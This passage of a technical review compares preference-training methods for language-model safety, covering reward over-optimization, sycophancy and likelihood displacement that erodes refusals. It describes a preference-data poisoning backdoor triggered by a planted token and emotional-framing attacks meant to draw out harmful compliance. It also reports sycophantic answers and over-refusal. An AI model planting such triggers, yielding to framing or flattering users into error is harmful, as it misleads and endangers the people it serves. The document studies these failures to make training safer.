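The models trained on cybercrime data had barely learned to refuse cybercrime, so there was very little refusal to carry over to violence. GRPO on Llama, trained entirely on cybercrime data, scored 43.9% on cybercrime prompts and 39.5% on violence. Karouzos and colleagues nevertheless read the low scores after SFT on cybercrime data as evidence that learning to refuse cybercrime doesn't carry over to violence.

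The responses were probably the problem, because the safer response in a PKU-SafeRLHF pair can still be harmful. Janiak and colleagues left out pairs in which both responses were unsafe, but Karouzos and colleagues describe no such filter. If they didn't filter the pairs, SFT would have trained the models to imitate some harmful answers, and preference training would have rewarded others.

The teacher's answers fixed this, since almost all of them were presumably safe. Models trained on its answers about violence also scored above 99% on cybercrime under nearly every method, even though the teacher had written no answers about cybercrime. They were far safer on cybercrime than models trained on the original cybercrime preferences.

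In summarization, Karouzos and colleagues separated the effect of the teacher's quality from that of the prompts' relevance. They tested the models on news articles, but first had the teacher summarize Reddit posts, the training domain. For DPO, this raised the share of summaries that a judge preferred to the human reference from 58.1% to 62.9%. When the teacher summarized news articles instead, the share rose to 78.5%, so relevance mattered more than the teacher's quality. They did not repeat this check for safety, where the high cybercrime scores suggest that the teacher's quality mattered more.

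The experiment can't show that AI labels beat human labels, because using the teacher changed the prompts, the preferred responses and the source of the preference at once, and nobody collected human preferences on the teacher's answers for comparison. The setup is closer to what Sharma and colleagues studied, a small model imitating a bigger one, than to the experiment by Lee and colleagues.

The teacher also received instructions that the trained models did not. These included a warning that the request might be harmful and directions to acknowledge the user's need without judgement, decline firmly and suggest safe alternatives. The trained models saw only the request and the answer, so they were learning to respond as the teacher did, but without the warning.

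### PPO, DPO and the loss of variety

On Llama, the teacher's answers brought every method except PPO above 95%. After SFT on both types of harm, PPO with cybercrime preferences scored 44.0% on Llama and 49.5% on OLMo.

This looks more like a failed training run than a weakness of PPO. Before any training, OLMo scored about 12 points higher on violence than on cybercrime. SFT removed that difference and GRPO did not bring it back, but all four PPO models showed a difference of 11.9 to 12.9 points. Their known scores were also within about 1.5 points of the untrained model's. PPO seems either to have undone the SFT or never to have built on it. The reward signal was evidently usable, because GRPO reached 96% when it also learned from a reward model trained on the teacher's answers. PPO also produced very safe models in the experiments by Xu and colleagues and by Janiak and colleagues.

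DPO failed differently on OLMo. SFT on the teacher's answers gave a score of 95.6% on violence, and DPO on the same data then lowered it to 63.1%. KTO and ORPO caused no such drop. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO can overwrite what SFT taught. DPO's learning rate may also have contributed. It was more than 12 times KTO's, although KTO usually needs the higher rate. Each combination of model, data and method has only one score, so it isn't clear how often this would happen.

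Training on the teacher's answers made the models' writing much less varied, at least in summarization, the only task where Karouzos and colleagues measured it. They sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 articles from the Llama models and scored how much the summaries differed in meaning. The score was 0.46 after SFT on Reddit data and 0.24 after DPO on the same domain. With the teacher's answers, it fell to 0.07 or 0.08 for SFT, DPO, KTO and ORPO. It stayed higher for PPO (0.22) and GRPO (0.25), which train on the model's own samples. About 10% of the summaries from the DPO model trained on the teacher's answers began with "The article discusses". The teacher's own summaries began that way equally often, and human-written summaries almost never did.

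Losing variety would matter less in refusals than in summaries. But a model that has learned only one kind of refusal for one kind of prompt might not refuse when the request comes inside a long story about a dying parent. The experiment doesn't show whether this happens, because its test changed the topic of the requests but not how they were presented. The test also included no harmless prompts about crime or violence, so some of the 96% could be over-refusal.

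### Could a labeler see past a sad story?

AI feedback is attractive as a defence against emotional framing because a developer can write down that a plea must not change the answer, and a model will apply that rule to hundreds of thousands of examples. Safety researchers already give such instructions to the models that judge their experiments. For example, the judge's instructions in *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) include the sentence "Judge the actual content provided, not how it is framed."

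Rules of this kind can work well for simple verdicts. In *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), a judge based on DeepSeek-V3.2 had to consider only the information a response supplied, not the intent behind the request. It agreed with one author on 98.6% of 624 responses. But that test did not vary the emotional content of the requests. Deciding whether a response contains usable instructions is also easier than choosing between a kind refusal and a kind answer that reveals slightly too much.

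How a biased labeler would affect training depends on which side of 50% it ends up. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes AI feedback as replacing the probability that a person prefers a response with the probability that a model does. Write p(x) for the probability that the labeler prefers refusing to complying with prompt x. If the reward model learns the labels exactly, the Bradley-Terry model gives

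$$r(x,\text{refuse}) - r(x,\text{comply}) = \log\frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the labeler prefers refusal 90% of the time for a plain request but only 60% of the time when the user mentions a bereavement. The reward gap between refusing and complying falls from 2.2 to 0.4. With β at 0.1 and a reference model that refuses half the time, the trained model would still refuse 98% of the framed requests. If the labeler preferred refusal only 40% of the time for those requests, the trained model would refuse less than 2% of them. Training at a low β therefore hides a small bias in the labeler but amplifies one large enough to reverse which response the labeler usually prefers. In theory this holds for both PPO and DPO.

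*Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) is the most direct test of whether emotional language can sway an AI judge. It examined seven persuasion techniques, including pity, flattery and appeals to authority, and found that such cues can systematically bias judges. However, the appeals were in the responses being graded. In a framing attack, the appeal is in the user's request, and the labeler reads it alongside two responses that may both be sympathetic. No published experiment appears to have added an emotional story to a harmful request and measured how often an AI labeler switches its preference from refusal to compliance.

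Released chatbots become more compliant under persuasion, and developers use similar models as labelers. This is concerning, but a model may detect a manipulation in someone else's conversation even if the same manipulation would have worked on the model directly.

A written rule may not cure the bias either. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), AI judges saw an earlier score before giving their own. The researchers tried remedies on only one combination of model and task, where neither an explicit warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the earlier score's influence. The wording of a rule can matter too. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two sets of instructions with the same meaning led to different majority verdicts in 5 of 20 cases. Bai and colleagues partly addressed this problem by drawing a principle at random for each label. They found that the resulting reward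 model was noticeably more robust than one based on a single principle.

A model trained on a teacher's answers can pick up the teacher's weakness to framing attacks. Karouzos and colleagues kept every answer the teacher wrote and marked it as preferred. If a sad story had led the teacher to comply with a harmful request, that answer would have been marked as preferred too. A separate judge, shown the request without the story, could catch many such cases.

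The same idea would work for preference labels. Lee and colleagues found that the order of two responses could sway their labeler, so they had it label each pair in both orders and averaged the results. A developer could test for framing in a similar way, by having the labeler compare the same two responses with and without the user's story. The story shouldn't affect whether the labeler prefers refusal, though it may properly affect which of two refusals is kinder. Before any training, the developer could count the pairs on which the verdict switched to measure how much framing sways the labeler.

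None of this helps if the training prompts contain no pleas. AI feedback has a practical advantage over human labeling here, because a model can also write the prompts. Bai and colleagues generated about 140,000 of their attack prompts this way, and a developer could generate emotional stories the same way.

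## Over-optimizing the reward under PPO and under DPO

A biased labeler's effect on a model also depends on how strongly training optimizes the reward. Over-optimizing raises the measured reward but lowers true quality. If that reward is too high for warm and agreeable answers, long training might teach a model to give in to a sad story. PPO and DPO could differ here because only PPO trains against a separate reward model.

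### True quality rises, then falls

Finding the point where quality starts to fall requires a measure of true quality, and paying people to rate responses throughout training is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the truth. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses and used 90,000 of them to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then used PPO to train a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores during training.

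The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, this formula fitted the gold score well:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constant a sets how fast quality improves at first, and b sets how fast the proxy's errors eat into the gain. Quality peaks where the derivative is zero, at

$$d^* = e^{a/b-1}, \qquad R(d^*) = b\,d^*$$

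Larger proxies reached higher gold scores. Since a was nearly the same for every size, the improvement must have come from a smaller b. Small changes in b greatly affect both where quality peaks and how high the peak is. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, quality peaks at a KL divergence of about 20. With b = 0.3, it peaks at about 106, and the gain at the peak is 73% larger.

The language model's size mattered much less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from training than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

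More preference data also raised the gold score, but Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the relationship, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Four times as much new data helped, but going through the same data four times didn't. A data set with only a few hundred emotional requests might therefore teach a reward model little about them, though the experiment didn't test particular kinds of request.

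The KL penalty protected against over-optimization less than it was meant to. At a given KL divergence, it raised the proxy score but not the gold score, so it acted much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

They also warn against using KL divergence to compare how much different methods have optimized. Best-of-n sampling improved quality, and then over-optimized, at a far lower KL divergence than PPO. Its divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. Janiak and colleagues tested best-of-16 sampling, which has a divergence of only 1.8, and let PPO go up to about 6. Comparing PPO and DPO models at equal KL divergence is better than ignoring how far they have moved, but it doesn't guarantee that both have been optimized equally.

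### The same curve without a reward model

The log-ratio in DPO's loss acts as an implicit reward, and training can over-optimize that too. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested this with DPO, IPO and SLiC. SLiC is a related method whose loss stops widening the gap between preferred and rejected responses once the gap reaches a set size.

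Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters were trained to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of β for each loss. GPT-4 then judged how often each model's summary was better than the one in the data set.

Quality under DPO rose and then fell, as it did under PPO. When β allowed a large KL divergence, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data and got worse with further training. A developer who runs DPO for the usual one or more full passes could easily train past that point.

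No single KL budget was best for every model. At the same β, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its reference than the larger ones and got worse almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to over-optimization, and with IPO it showed little or none. In DPO the language model is also the reward model, so a smaller language model means a smaller reward model. That may explain why model size mattered here even though Gao and colleagues found that the size of the language model hardly affects the peak, since the size of the reward model did matter in their experiment.

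IPO generally stayed closer to the reference model than DPO did at the same β, while SLiC behaved much like DPO. When the implicit-reward gap between the preferred and rejected responses overshoots its target, IPO's loss narrows it, while SLiC's only stops widening it. This may explain why SLiC didn't stay as close to the reference model as IPO did.

Gao's formula fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in the square root of KL divergence fitted them about as well as Gao's formula did, so the fit is weak evidence that PPO and DPO follow the same law.

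The usual training statistics did not reveal the decline. For DPO and SLiC, the loss and the implicit reward's accuracy at picking the preferred response were only weakly related to the quality of the summaries, so a developer has to test the model's outputs.

The models over-learned response length, and the smaller the model, the more closely its implicit reward tracked it. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that models with limited capacity rely more on simple features of the data. Correcting for length did not prevent over-optimization, so length was only one such feature. Warmth could be another, but the experiment didn't test it, and its task, summarizing Reddit posts, gives a model few occasions to refuse.

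### How each method goes wrong

As PPO changes the language model, its responses become less like those the reward model was trained on, and the reward model scores some of them too highly. PPO can reward such a response only after the language model has written it, so a developer who reads the highest-scoring samples may notice the problem.

DPO's data cover only a tiny fraction of all possible responses, so its loss can't rule out models that favour responses nobody labeled, as in Xu and colleagues' three-response example. Rafailov and colleagues tested whether training can produce such models, using a small network that chose one of three options at each step. They fine-tuned it on one preferred sequence and then trained it on a single preference pair. Under DPO, IPO and SLiC, the network moved substantial probability onto sequences outside the pair, while the sequences in the pair became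 less likely.

If a user mentions a dying parent and asks for something dangerous, a reward model might overrate a tender reply that includes one dangerous detail, and PPO would reinforce that reply whenever the model wrote it. For the same request, DPO might shift probability from both labeled responses to a third, such as a refusal that also gives hints. Nothing in DPO's training would show the developer that third response. These are only possibilities, and neither mechanism implies that the unexpected response will be more harmful than the ones in the data.

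### Over-optimization can also produce refusals

Models trained for safety have often erred by being too cautious. For example, Janiak and colleagues limited PPO's KL divergence because of false refusals.

*Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* attributes similar caution in SafeRLHF, a PPO method, to over-optimizing for harmlessness. On Mistral 7B, GPT-4o gave SafeRLHF 8.5 for harmlessness and 3.4 for helpfulness, compared with 6.3 and 4.9 for a simple DPO method that put safety first. The two methods differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to over-optimization alone, but SafeRLHF was the more cautious of the two, which is the opposite of giving in more easily.

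Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what decides the direction. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear, for example by agreeing with a false belief. Their result applies to any behaviour that a response either shows or doesn't, including compliance with a harmful request. Let p be the probability that the reference model complies, and let m be the average of e^{r/β} over all its complying responses or all its refusals. In the exact solution to PPO's objective, the probability of complying changes by

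$$\frac{p\,(1-p)}{Z}\,\big(m_{\text{comply}} - m_{\text{refuse}}\big)$$

where Z is the average of e^{r/β} over all responses. Optimization therefore increases compliance only on prompts where m is larger for complying responses than for refusals.

The exponential gives a few extreme scores great influence, especially when β is low. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reference model complies with a tearful request half the time. Every refusal earns a reward of 1. Of the complying responses, 99% earn 0, but 1% are so warm and fluent that they earn 4. At a β of 1, the trained model complies 36% of the time, so training has made it safer. At a β of 0.5, it complies 81% of the time. The stronger optimization has made it much less safe, even though the reference model's refusals earn far more on average than its complying responses.

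Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a previous one. For each question, they sampled 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. They then applied more optimization by increasing N in best-of-N sampling. Sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others.

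### Do preference data reward agreement?

Earlier work from Anthropic had already found that people somewhat prefer responses that agree with them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to compare responses on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, in 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's public preference data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which response people preferred. But no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful responses.

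Further optimization against a preference model had mixed effects in tests by Sharma and colleagues. They used the preference model from Claude 2's training, which had learned from human labels for helpfulness and AI labels for harmlessness. In one test, the user attributed a poem to the wrong poet and asked for an analysis of it. Responses repeated the mistake less often under best-of-N sampling but more often as Claude 2's reinforcement learning went on. Both methods used the same preference model, but they started from different language models, so the method of optimization may not explain the difference.

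Agreement is sometimes the right response, for example when the user's claim is true. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates warranted from unwarranted agreement in three human preference datasets. In Anthropic's data, the preferred response was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. The difference was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on competing responses, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which samples people from five countries. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where agreement was appropriate.

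The data sets disagreed most on some of the cases relevant to framing attacks. When users made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the margin in favour of agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 points in Community Alignment. A developer can therefore change how much a reward favours agreement by choosing different raters and prompts, without changing the algorithm.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also varied the amount of training. They used GRPO to train Llama 3.2 3B against an AI judge with a written rubric. They picked 20 desirable values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. For each value, they trained one model with a rubric that emphasized it and another with a rubric that emphasized its opposite. The table shows how much more often the models trained to show the value agreed with users inappropriately.

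| GRPO steps | Difference in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 points |
| 250 | 1.07 points |
| 500 | 1.66 points |
| 1,000 | 2.95 points |

The bias grew steadily with training, but it stayed small. After 1,000 steps, the rates were 39.9% with the values emphasized, 36.9% with their opposites emphasized and 37.9% with a neutral judge. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions. The rubrics still give developers who use AI feedback a reason for caution. Claude Opus wrote them from instructions that never mentioned sycophancy, yet its rubric for supportiveness penalized responses that challenged the user's position. A similar rule could lead a judge to mark down a refusal to a grieving user.

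### DPO can spread sycophancy without sycophantic examples

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect of DPO in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They asked models 1,000 factual questions that the models could answer correctly, then objected to each answer in 11 ways, such as claiming that an expert disagreed. OLMo-3-7B switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO.

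The preference data contained no obvious examples of this behaviour. Half the pairs compared responses from a large model, Qwen3-32B, with responses from a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, which was 22.5 times less sycophantic. DPO on these pairs alone gave a sycophancy rate of 35%. When the researchers reversed the labels, so that the tiny model's responses were preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%. The trained model had apparently learned how the two Qwen models differed, including in sycophancy, even though no individual pair made that difference visible.

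Changing the loss helped much less. Six other preference losses, including KTO, ORPO and SimPO, produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO. SFT on the preferred responses alone produced less than half of DPO's increase, which suggests that the contrast between preferred and rejected responses caused much of the increase. But in the official version of another model, Tülu 3 8B, sycophancy fell slightly after DPO on responses from a mixed pool of models.

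Sycophancy also rose with the number of training pairs, and it took at least 75,000 pairs to reach the level of the finished DPO model. Adding pairs increases both the variety of the data and the number of training steps, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of longer optimization.

The same kind of transfer might affect resistance to framing. If the teacher that writes the preferred responses gives in to emotional stories more often than the teacher that writes the rejected ones, DPO could pass on that weakness even when the data contain no such stories. Measuring the framing effect on both teachers before training would be an easy check, but Blank et al. did not do this. Neither they nor Sharma et al., Shapira et al. or Bhattacharjee et al. tested whether the models that became more sycophantic also complied with more harmful requests.

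### Warm models and harmful requests

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) did measure both in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They had GPT-4o rewrite chatbot responses in a warmer style while keeping their content, then fine-tuned five models, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten responses. They compared each model with its original version on factual and medical questions. The table shows how much the training increased the models' errors.

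| User's message | Increase in errors |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 7.4 points |
| Question with admiration for the model | 5.2 points |
| Question with sadness | 11.9 points |
| Question with a false belief | 11.0 points |
| Question with a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

Training on the same conversations in a cold style did not cause a similar loss of accuracy, so the warmth itself was probably responsible. The loss was larger when users expressed sadness, but anger and happiness did not significantly change it. A test of emotional framing that used only angry users could therefore miss a weakness to sadness.

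Yet the warm models refused harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, about as often as the originals did. Ibrahim and colleagues took this as a sign that warmth had not weakened the models' safety training in general. A model can evidently become warmer and more sycophantic without becoming more willing to help with plain harmful requests.

The training data may have helped. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, describes sampling equally from six kinds of conversation, including refusals. GPT-4o had to preserve the meaning of the refusals too, so the models saw many examples of saying no kindly. The search for refusals relied on phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "Unfortunately", so some refusals probably had nothing to do with safety. A developer who trained for warmth without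 any refusals might get a worse result.

The researchers added sadness to the factual questions but not to the harmful requests, so this experiment doesn't test whether emotional framing makes a warm model more likely to comply with harmful requests. Sadness widened the accuracy gap on the factual questions, so a warm model that refuses a plain harmful request might still give in when the user is grieving. The researchers also used SFT to make the models warm, so the results can't show whether PPO or DPO would have done more harm with the same preference for warm answers.

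### Corrupted labels and unstable runs

Labels can also be wrong because someone has tampered with them. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor by adding a trigger to some training prompts and swapping the preferred and rejected responses, so that the model learned to answer harmfully when a prompt contained the trigger. With DPO, corrupting 0.5% of the data (about 212 of 42,537 examples) was enough when they chose the most influential examples with the help of a DPO model trained on clean data. Corrupting random examples took 4 to 5%. Earlier work, which they did not repeat, reported that PPO took at least 4%, and that choosing examples by their reward gap did not make poisoning it easier. The comparison suggests that DPO is more exposed to a well-informed attacker, but this is an attack on training, so it doesn't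 show that DPO models are more vulnerable to a framing attack by an ordinary user.

Even with clean labels, separate runs of the same method can produce different models. In *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, the preference vectors varied far more between seeds under PPO than under DPO. If the point at which PPO starts to over-optimize varies as much, comparing a single run of each method could make either one look more robust.

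## When DPO training makes a model refuse less

DPO can make a model less safe even when nobody has tampered with the labels. When Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained a small network on a single preference pair, DPO made both responses in the pair less likely. If both responses are refusals, the probability they lose may go to harmful answers. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found that this can happen in real language models, even when the training is meant only to teach refusal.

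### How the loss improves while both responses lose probability

For each pair, the DPO loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses. The loss falls whenever this gap widens, which can happen even if both responses become less probable, as long as the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor.

Suppose a model has three possible responses to a harmful request: a polite refusal, a curt refusal and a harmful answer. The training pair contains the two refusals, with the polite one preferred. The table gives the loss at a β of 0.1, using invented numbers.

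| | Polite refusal | Curt refusal | Harmful answer | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.693 |
| Good outcome | 80% | 8% | 12% | 0.585 |
| Bad outcome | 10% | 1% | 89% | 0.585 |

In both outcomes, the polite refusal is ten times as probable as the curt one, so the loss is the same. But the model refuses 88% of the time in the first outcome and 11% in the second. Every response here starts with a substantial probability, unlike in Xu and colleagues' three-response example.

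Razin and colleagues define likelihood displacement as what happens when the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls while the loss improves. They call it benign if the probability moves to responses that are just as good, such as another polite refusal, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. Other researchers had already noticed the fall and attributed it to limited model capacity, the number of training examples or tokens, or the SFT stage before DPO.

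### Preferring "No" to "Never"

To test those explanations, Razin and colleagues trained models on one prompt at a time, with one-token answers. Each prompt gave a statement and asked whether the model would say it. In a talk with the same title as the paper, Razin (2025) gave as an example the statement that bad acts are sometimes necessary to achieve important goals.

After a short SFT stage, the researchers ran 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt, training the model to prefer "No" to "Never". On OLMo-1B, a small open model, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01. After five steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 40 percentage points on average, even though both responses used in training expressed disagreement.

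The reversal did not last. By step 25, almost all the probability had moved to "no" and "No" with a space in front, which are separate tokens with the same meaning. On Gemma-2B, a Google model, the paper reports that the probability of "No" fell from 0.65 to 0.44, but this is the largest fall between any two steps of training. By step 100, "No" was 84 points more probable than at the start. But training rarely repeats one prompt 100 times, so an ordinary run could end before the model recovers.

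The reversal doesn't require large data sets or long responses, since the experiment used neither. It doesn't require SFT either. Without SFT, the probability on OLMo-1B moved only to harmless variants of "No", but on Gemma-2B, "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most probability early in training in seven of ten runs. The reversal also happened on OLMo-1B when IPO replaced DPO, with "Yes" gaining 50 points after 25 steps.

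### Why similar responses are risky

A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called a hidden embedding. It also stores a vector for each token it can produce. A token's score is the inner product of its vector with the hidden embedding, and a higher score means a higher probability.

When "No" is preferred to "Never", a DPO step moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. Whatever the two vectors share cancels out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each vector has two entries, one for how negative a word is and one for how emphatic:

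| Token | Vector | Change in score per unit step |
|---|---|---|
| No | (2, 1) | −2 |
| Never | (2, 3) | −6 |
| Yes | (−2, 0) | 0 |

The difference between "No" and "Never" is (0, −2), which contains no information about negativity. A step in that direction lowers "Never" more than "No", as the loss requires, but "Yes" rises relative to both. In Gemma-2B, the component of the real difference along the "No" vector had a length of 0.16, while the perpendicular component had a length of 3.14.

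Training also adjusts the token vectors, which helps raise the probability of "No". Razin and colleagues prove that if training could change only those vectors, the preferred token's probability would never fall. Displacement occurs when the movement of the hidden embedding outweighs this effect.

A longer response has a hidden embedding at every position. For these, Razin and colleagues derived the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Write H_w for the sum of the hidden embeddings over the preferred response, and H_l for the same sum over the rejected one. Then

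$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

The first term is large when the model represents the two responses similarly. The second measures how strongly the preferred response's embeddings reinforce one another. The theory predicts that pairs with a higher score cause more displacement. The score simplifies that theory by setting many coefficients to 1. Only about 69% of those coefficients were positive in the models tested, so the score needed an empirical check.

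The researchers ranked pairs from two general preference data sets by CHES score and trained models on sets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. On the first data set, UltraFeedback, training on the lowest-scoring pairs made the preferred responses more probable, while training on higher-scoring pairs made them increasingly less probable. The amount of training can't explain this difference, since all the sets were the same size. Two other measures, the number of edits separating the texts and the similarity of their final embeddings, did not identify the pairs that lowered this probability.

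### Safety training that reduced refusals

The safety experiment started with two chat models that already refused most harmful requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The researchers used 435 of the 450 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench as prompts. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model labeled each response as a refusal or not. Refusals always ranked above non-refusals, and a general-purpose reward model ranked the two responses when both were of the same type.

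Because the models were already fairly safe, they refused in both responses to more than 70% of the prompts. In one pair, both of Llama's responses were almost identical refusals to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme. After one pass through the data with DPO, Llama wrote the email.

| Model | Refusals before DPO | Refusals after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
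| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, but refusals fell by similar amounts on the held-out 15% (about 65 prompts). A trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the fall, because the labels never rewarded a helpful answer over a refusal. The reward model's ranking of refusals wasn't responsible either, since breaking ties at random gave similar results.

A lower learning rate might have preserved more of the model's refusals. Razin and colleagues tried five rates and chose the largest that still improved the loss. For these pairs, it was five times the rate Xu and colleagues used for DPO. A developer who checked only the loss would have considered the run a success despite the lost refusals.

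### Which remedies worked

Razin and colleagues tried three remedies. The first added an SFT term to the loss, which directly rewards the model for making the preferred response more probable. The second replaced the model's own responses with "gold" pairs, each with a refusal and a non-refusal that people had labeled. The third kept the original loss but trained only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, after dividing each score by response length because a long rejected response tends to raise it.

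All three prevented the fall in refusals, and filtering raised the refusal rate more than the SFT term did. The table shows how each kind of training changed the average log-probability of the preferred responses.

| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO on gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 |
| DPO on the filtered 5% | −45.7 | −27.7 |

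Filtering did not stop displacement. The log-probability of the preferred response still fell by 27.7, making it about a trillion times less probable, yet the filtered Llama model refused more often than before. The probability must have moved largely to other refusals, since there are many ways to decline a request. The log-probability of the preferred response is therefore a poor substitute for counting refusals.

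The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of choosing better pairs. The full training set had about 370 pairs, or about 12 updates at 32 pairs each. The filtered set had about 18 pairs, less than one batch, so a single pass probably made only one update. Training on 18 random pairs would have shown how much of the benefit came from training less. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as the filtered set, but refusals fell again beyond that. Training on the gold pairs also used one-fifth of the learning rate used for the original pairs.

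A separate test supports the explanation based on similar responses. Pairs of two refusals, or of two non-refusals, usually had higher CHES scores than mixed pairs. When Razin and colleagues trained the models on only one of these two kinds, refusals fell about as much as with the full data set. A developer with reliable refusal labels could therefore remove most of the risky pairs by keeping only the mixed ones, without computing any embeddings.

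That would have a cost if the same data also taught helpfulness, as it did in Xu and colleagues' experiment.

### The loss and the pairs together

Changing either the loss or the data was enough to prevent the failure. DPO worked when the pairs clearly contrasted refusal with compliance, and the original pairs worked when the loss included an SFT term. Llama's fall from 74.4% to 33.4% therefore depended on both the algorithm and the data.

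The experiment also complicates the case for on-policy data. Xu and colleagues' models became very safe when trained on fresh responses with iterative DPO. Razin and colleagues also used the model's own responses but got the opposite result, and the gold pairs, which came from other models, caused no harm. A model that already refuses most requests will usually produce two similar refusals, so on-policy sampling can reduce response shift while making the pairs riskier. This problem is not inevitable, since Xu's models stayed safe through the later rounds. Razin and colleagues don't claim that it is, and they note that developers have often used DPO successfully.

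DPO's good safety results after Xu's filtering and on Janiak's LLaMA-7B fit the same explanation, since the training data in both cases contained only mixed pairs. But DPO did much worse on Qwen2 with mixed pairs, so training on them doesn't guarantee a safe model.

PPO might handle pairs of similar refusals better than DPO. If its reward model has learned from other pairs that refusals beat harmful answers, both refusals earn a high reward, so PPO shouldn't make either one rare. But a reward model trained mostly on pairs of refusals may learn little about harmful answers. Razin and colleagues didn't train PPO, KTO or ORPO on these pairs, so we can't use their experiment to rank those methods against DPO. ORPO includes an SFT term like the one that helped here, but ORPO was the least safe preference method in Janiak's experiment.

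None of the requests in this experiment came with an emotional story, so the size of any framing effect is unknown. The result is still relevant to developers who want to use DPO to make a model resist such stories. If the model already declines most of these requests, its two responses to a grieving user may both be gentle refusals with nearly the same wording. Training it to prefer the kinder one could then make it more likely to comply. Pairing a kind refusal with a kind but harmful answer would be safer, because it would train the model on the difference between refusing and complying.

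### Displacement in other losses and in reinforcement learning

*DPO-Shift* (2025) later reported displacement on test data too, with the probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses falling. It suggests this happens because the way developers now build preference data sets often produces two responses with similar meanings.

Changing the loss may help. Pipano et al. (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences*, replace the KL divergence behind DPO with other measures of how far the model has moved. They derive a condition that makes a loss resistant to displacement and propose SquaredPO, a loss that meets it. SquaredPO has stronger theoretical guarantees than DPO and performs about as well in practice. Switching to IPO didn't help in Razin's safety experiment, where the preferred responses lost more log-probability than under DPO (−73.4 on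 Gemma and −65.9 on Llama).

In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning with GRPO can have a related problem. They sampled eight answers to each mathematics question and kept the questions with both correct and incorrect answers. For each question, they made one GRPO update to the original model and measured how the probability of the correct answers changed. In many cases it barely rose, and on one 1.5-billion-parameter model it fell for a significant share of questions. They call this lazy likelihood displacement, a term that covers very small gains as well as losses.

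The cause resembles the one in DPO. GRPO penalizes every token of an incorrect answer equally, including correct steps it shares with correct answers. Removing all the penalties often made the correct answers gain several times as much probability, but the resulting model scored 1.3% lower on average than one trained with ordinary GRPO. Reducing the penalty only on the tokens that did the most harm worked better than ordinary GRPO on models from 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

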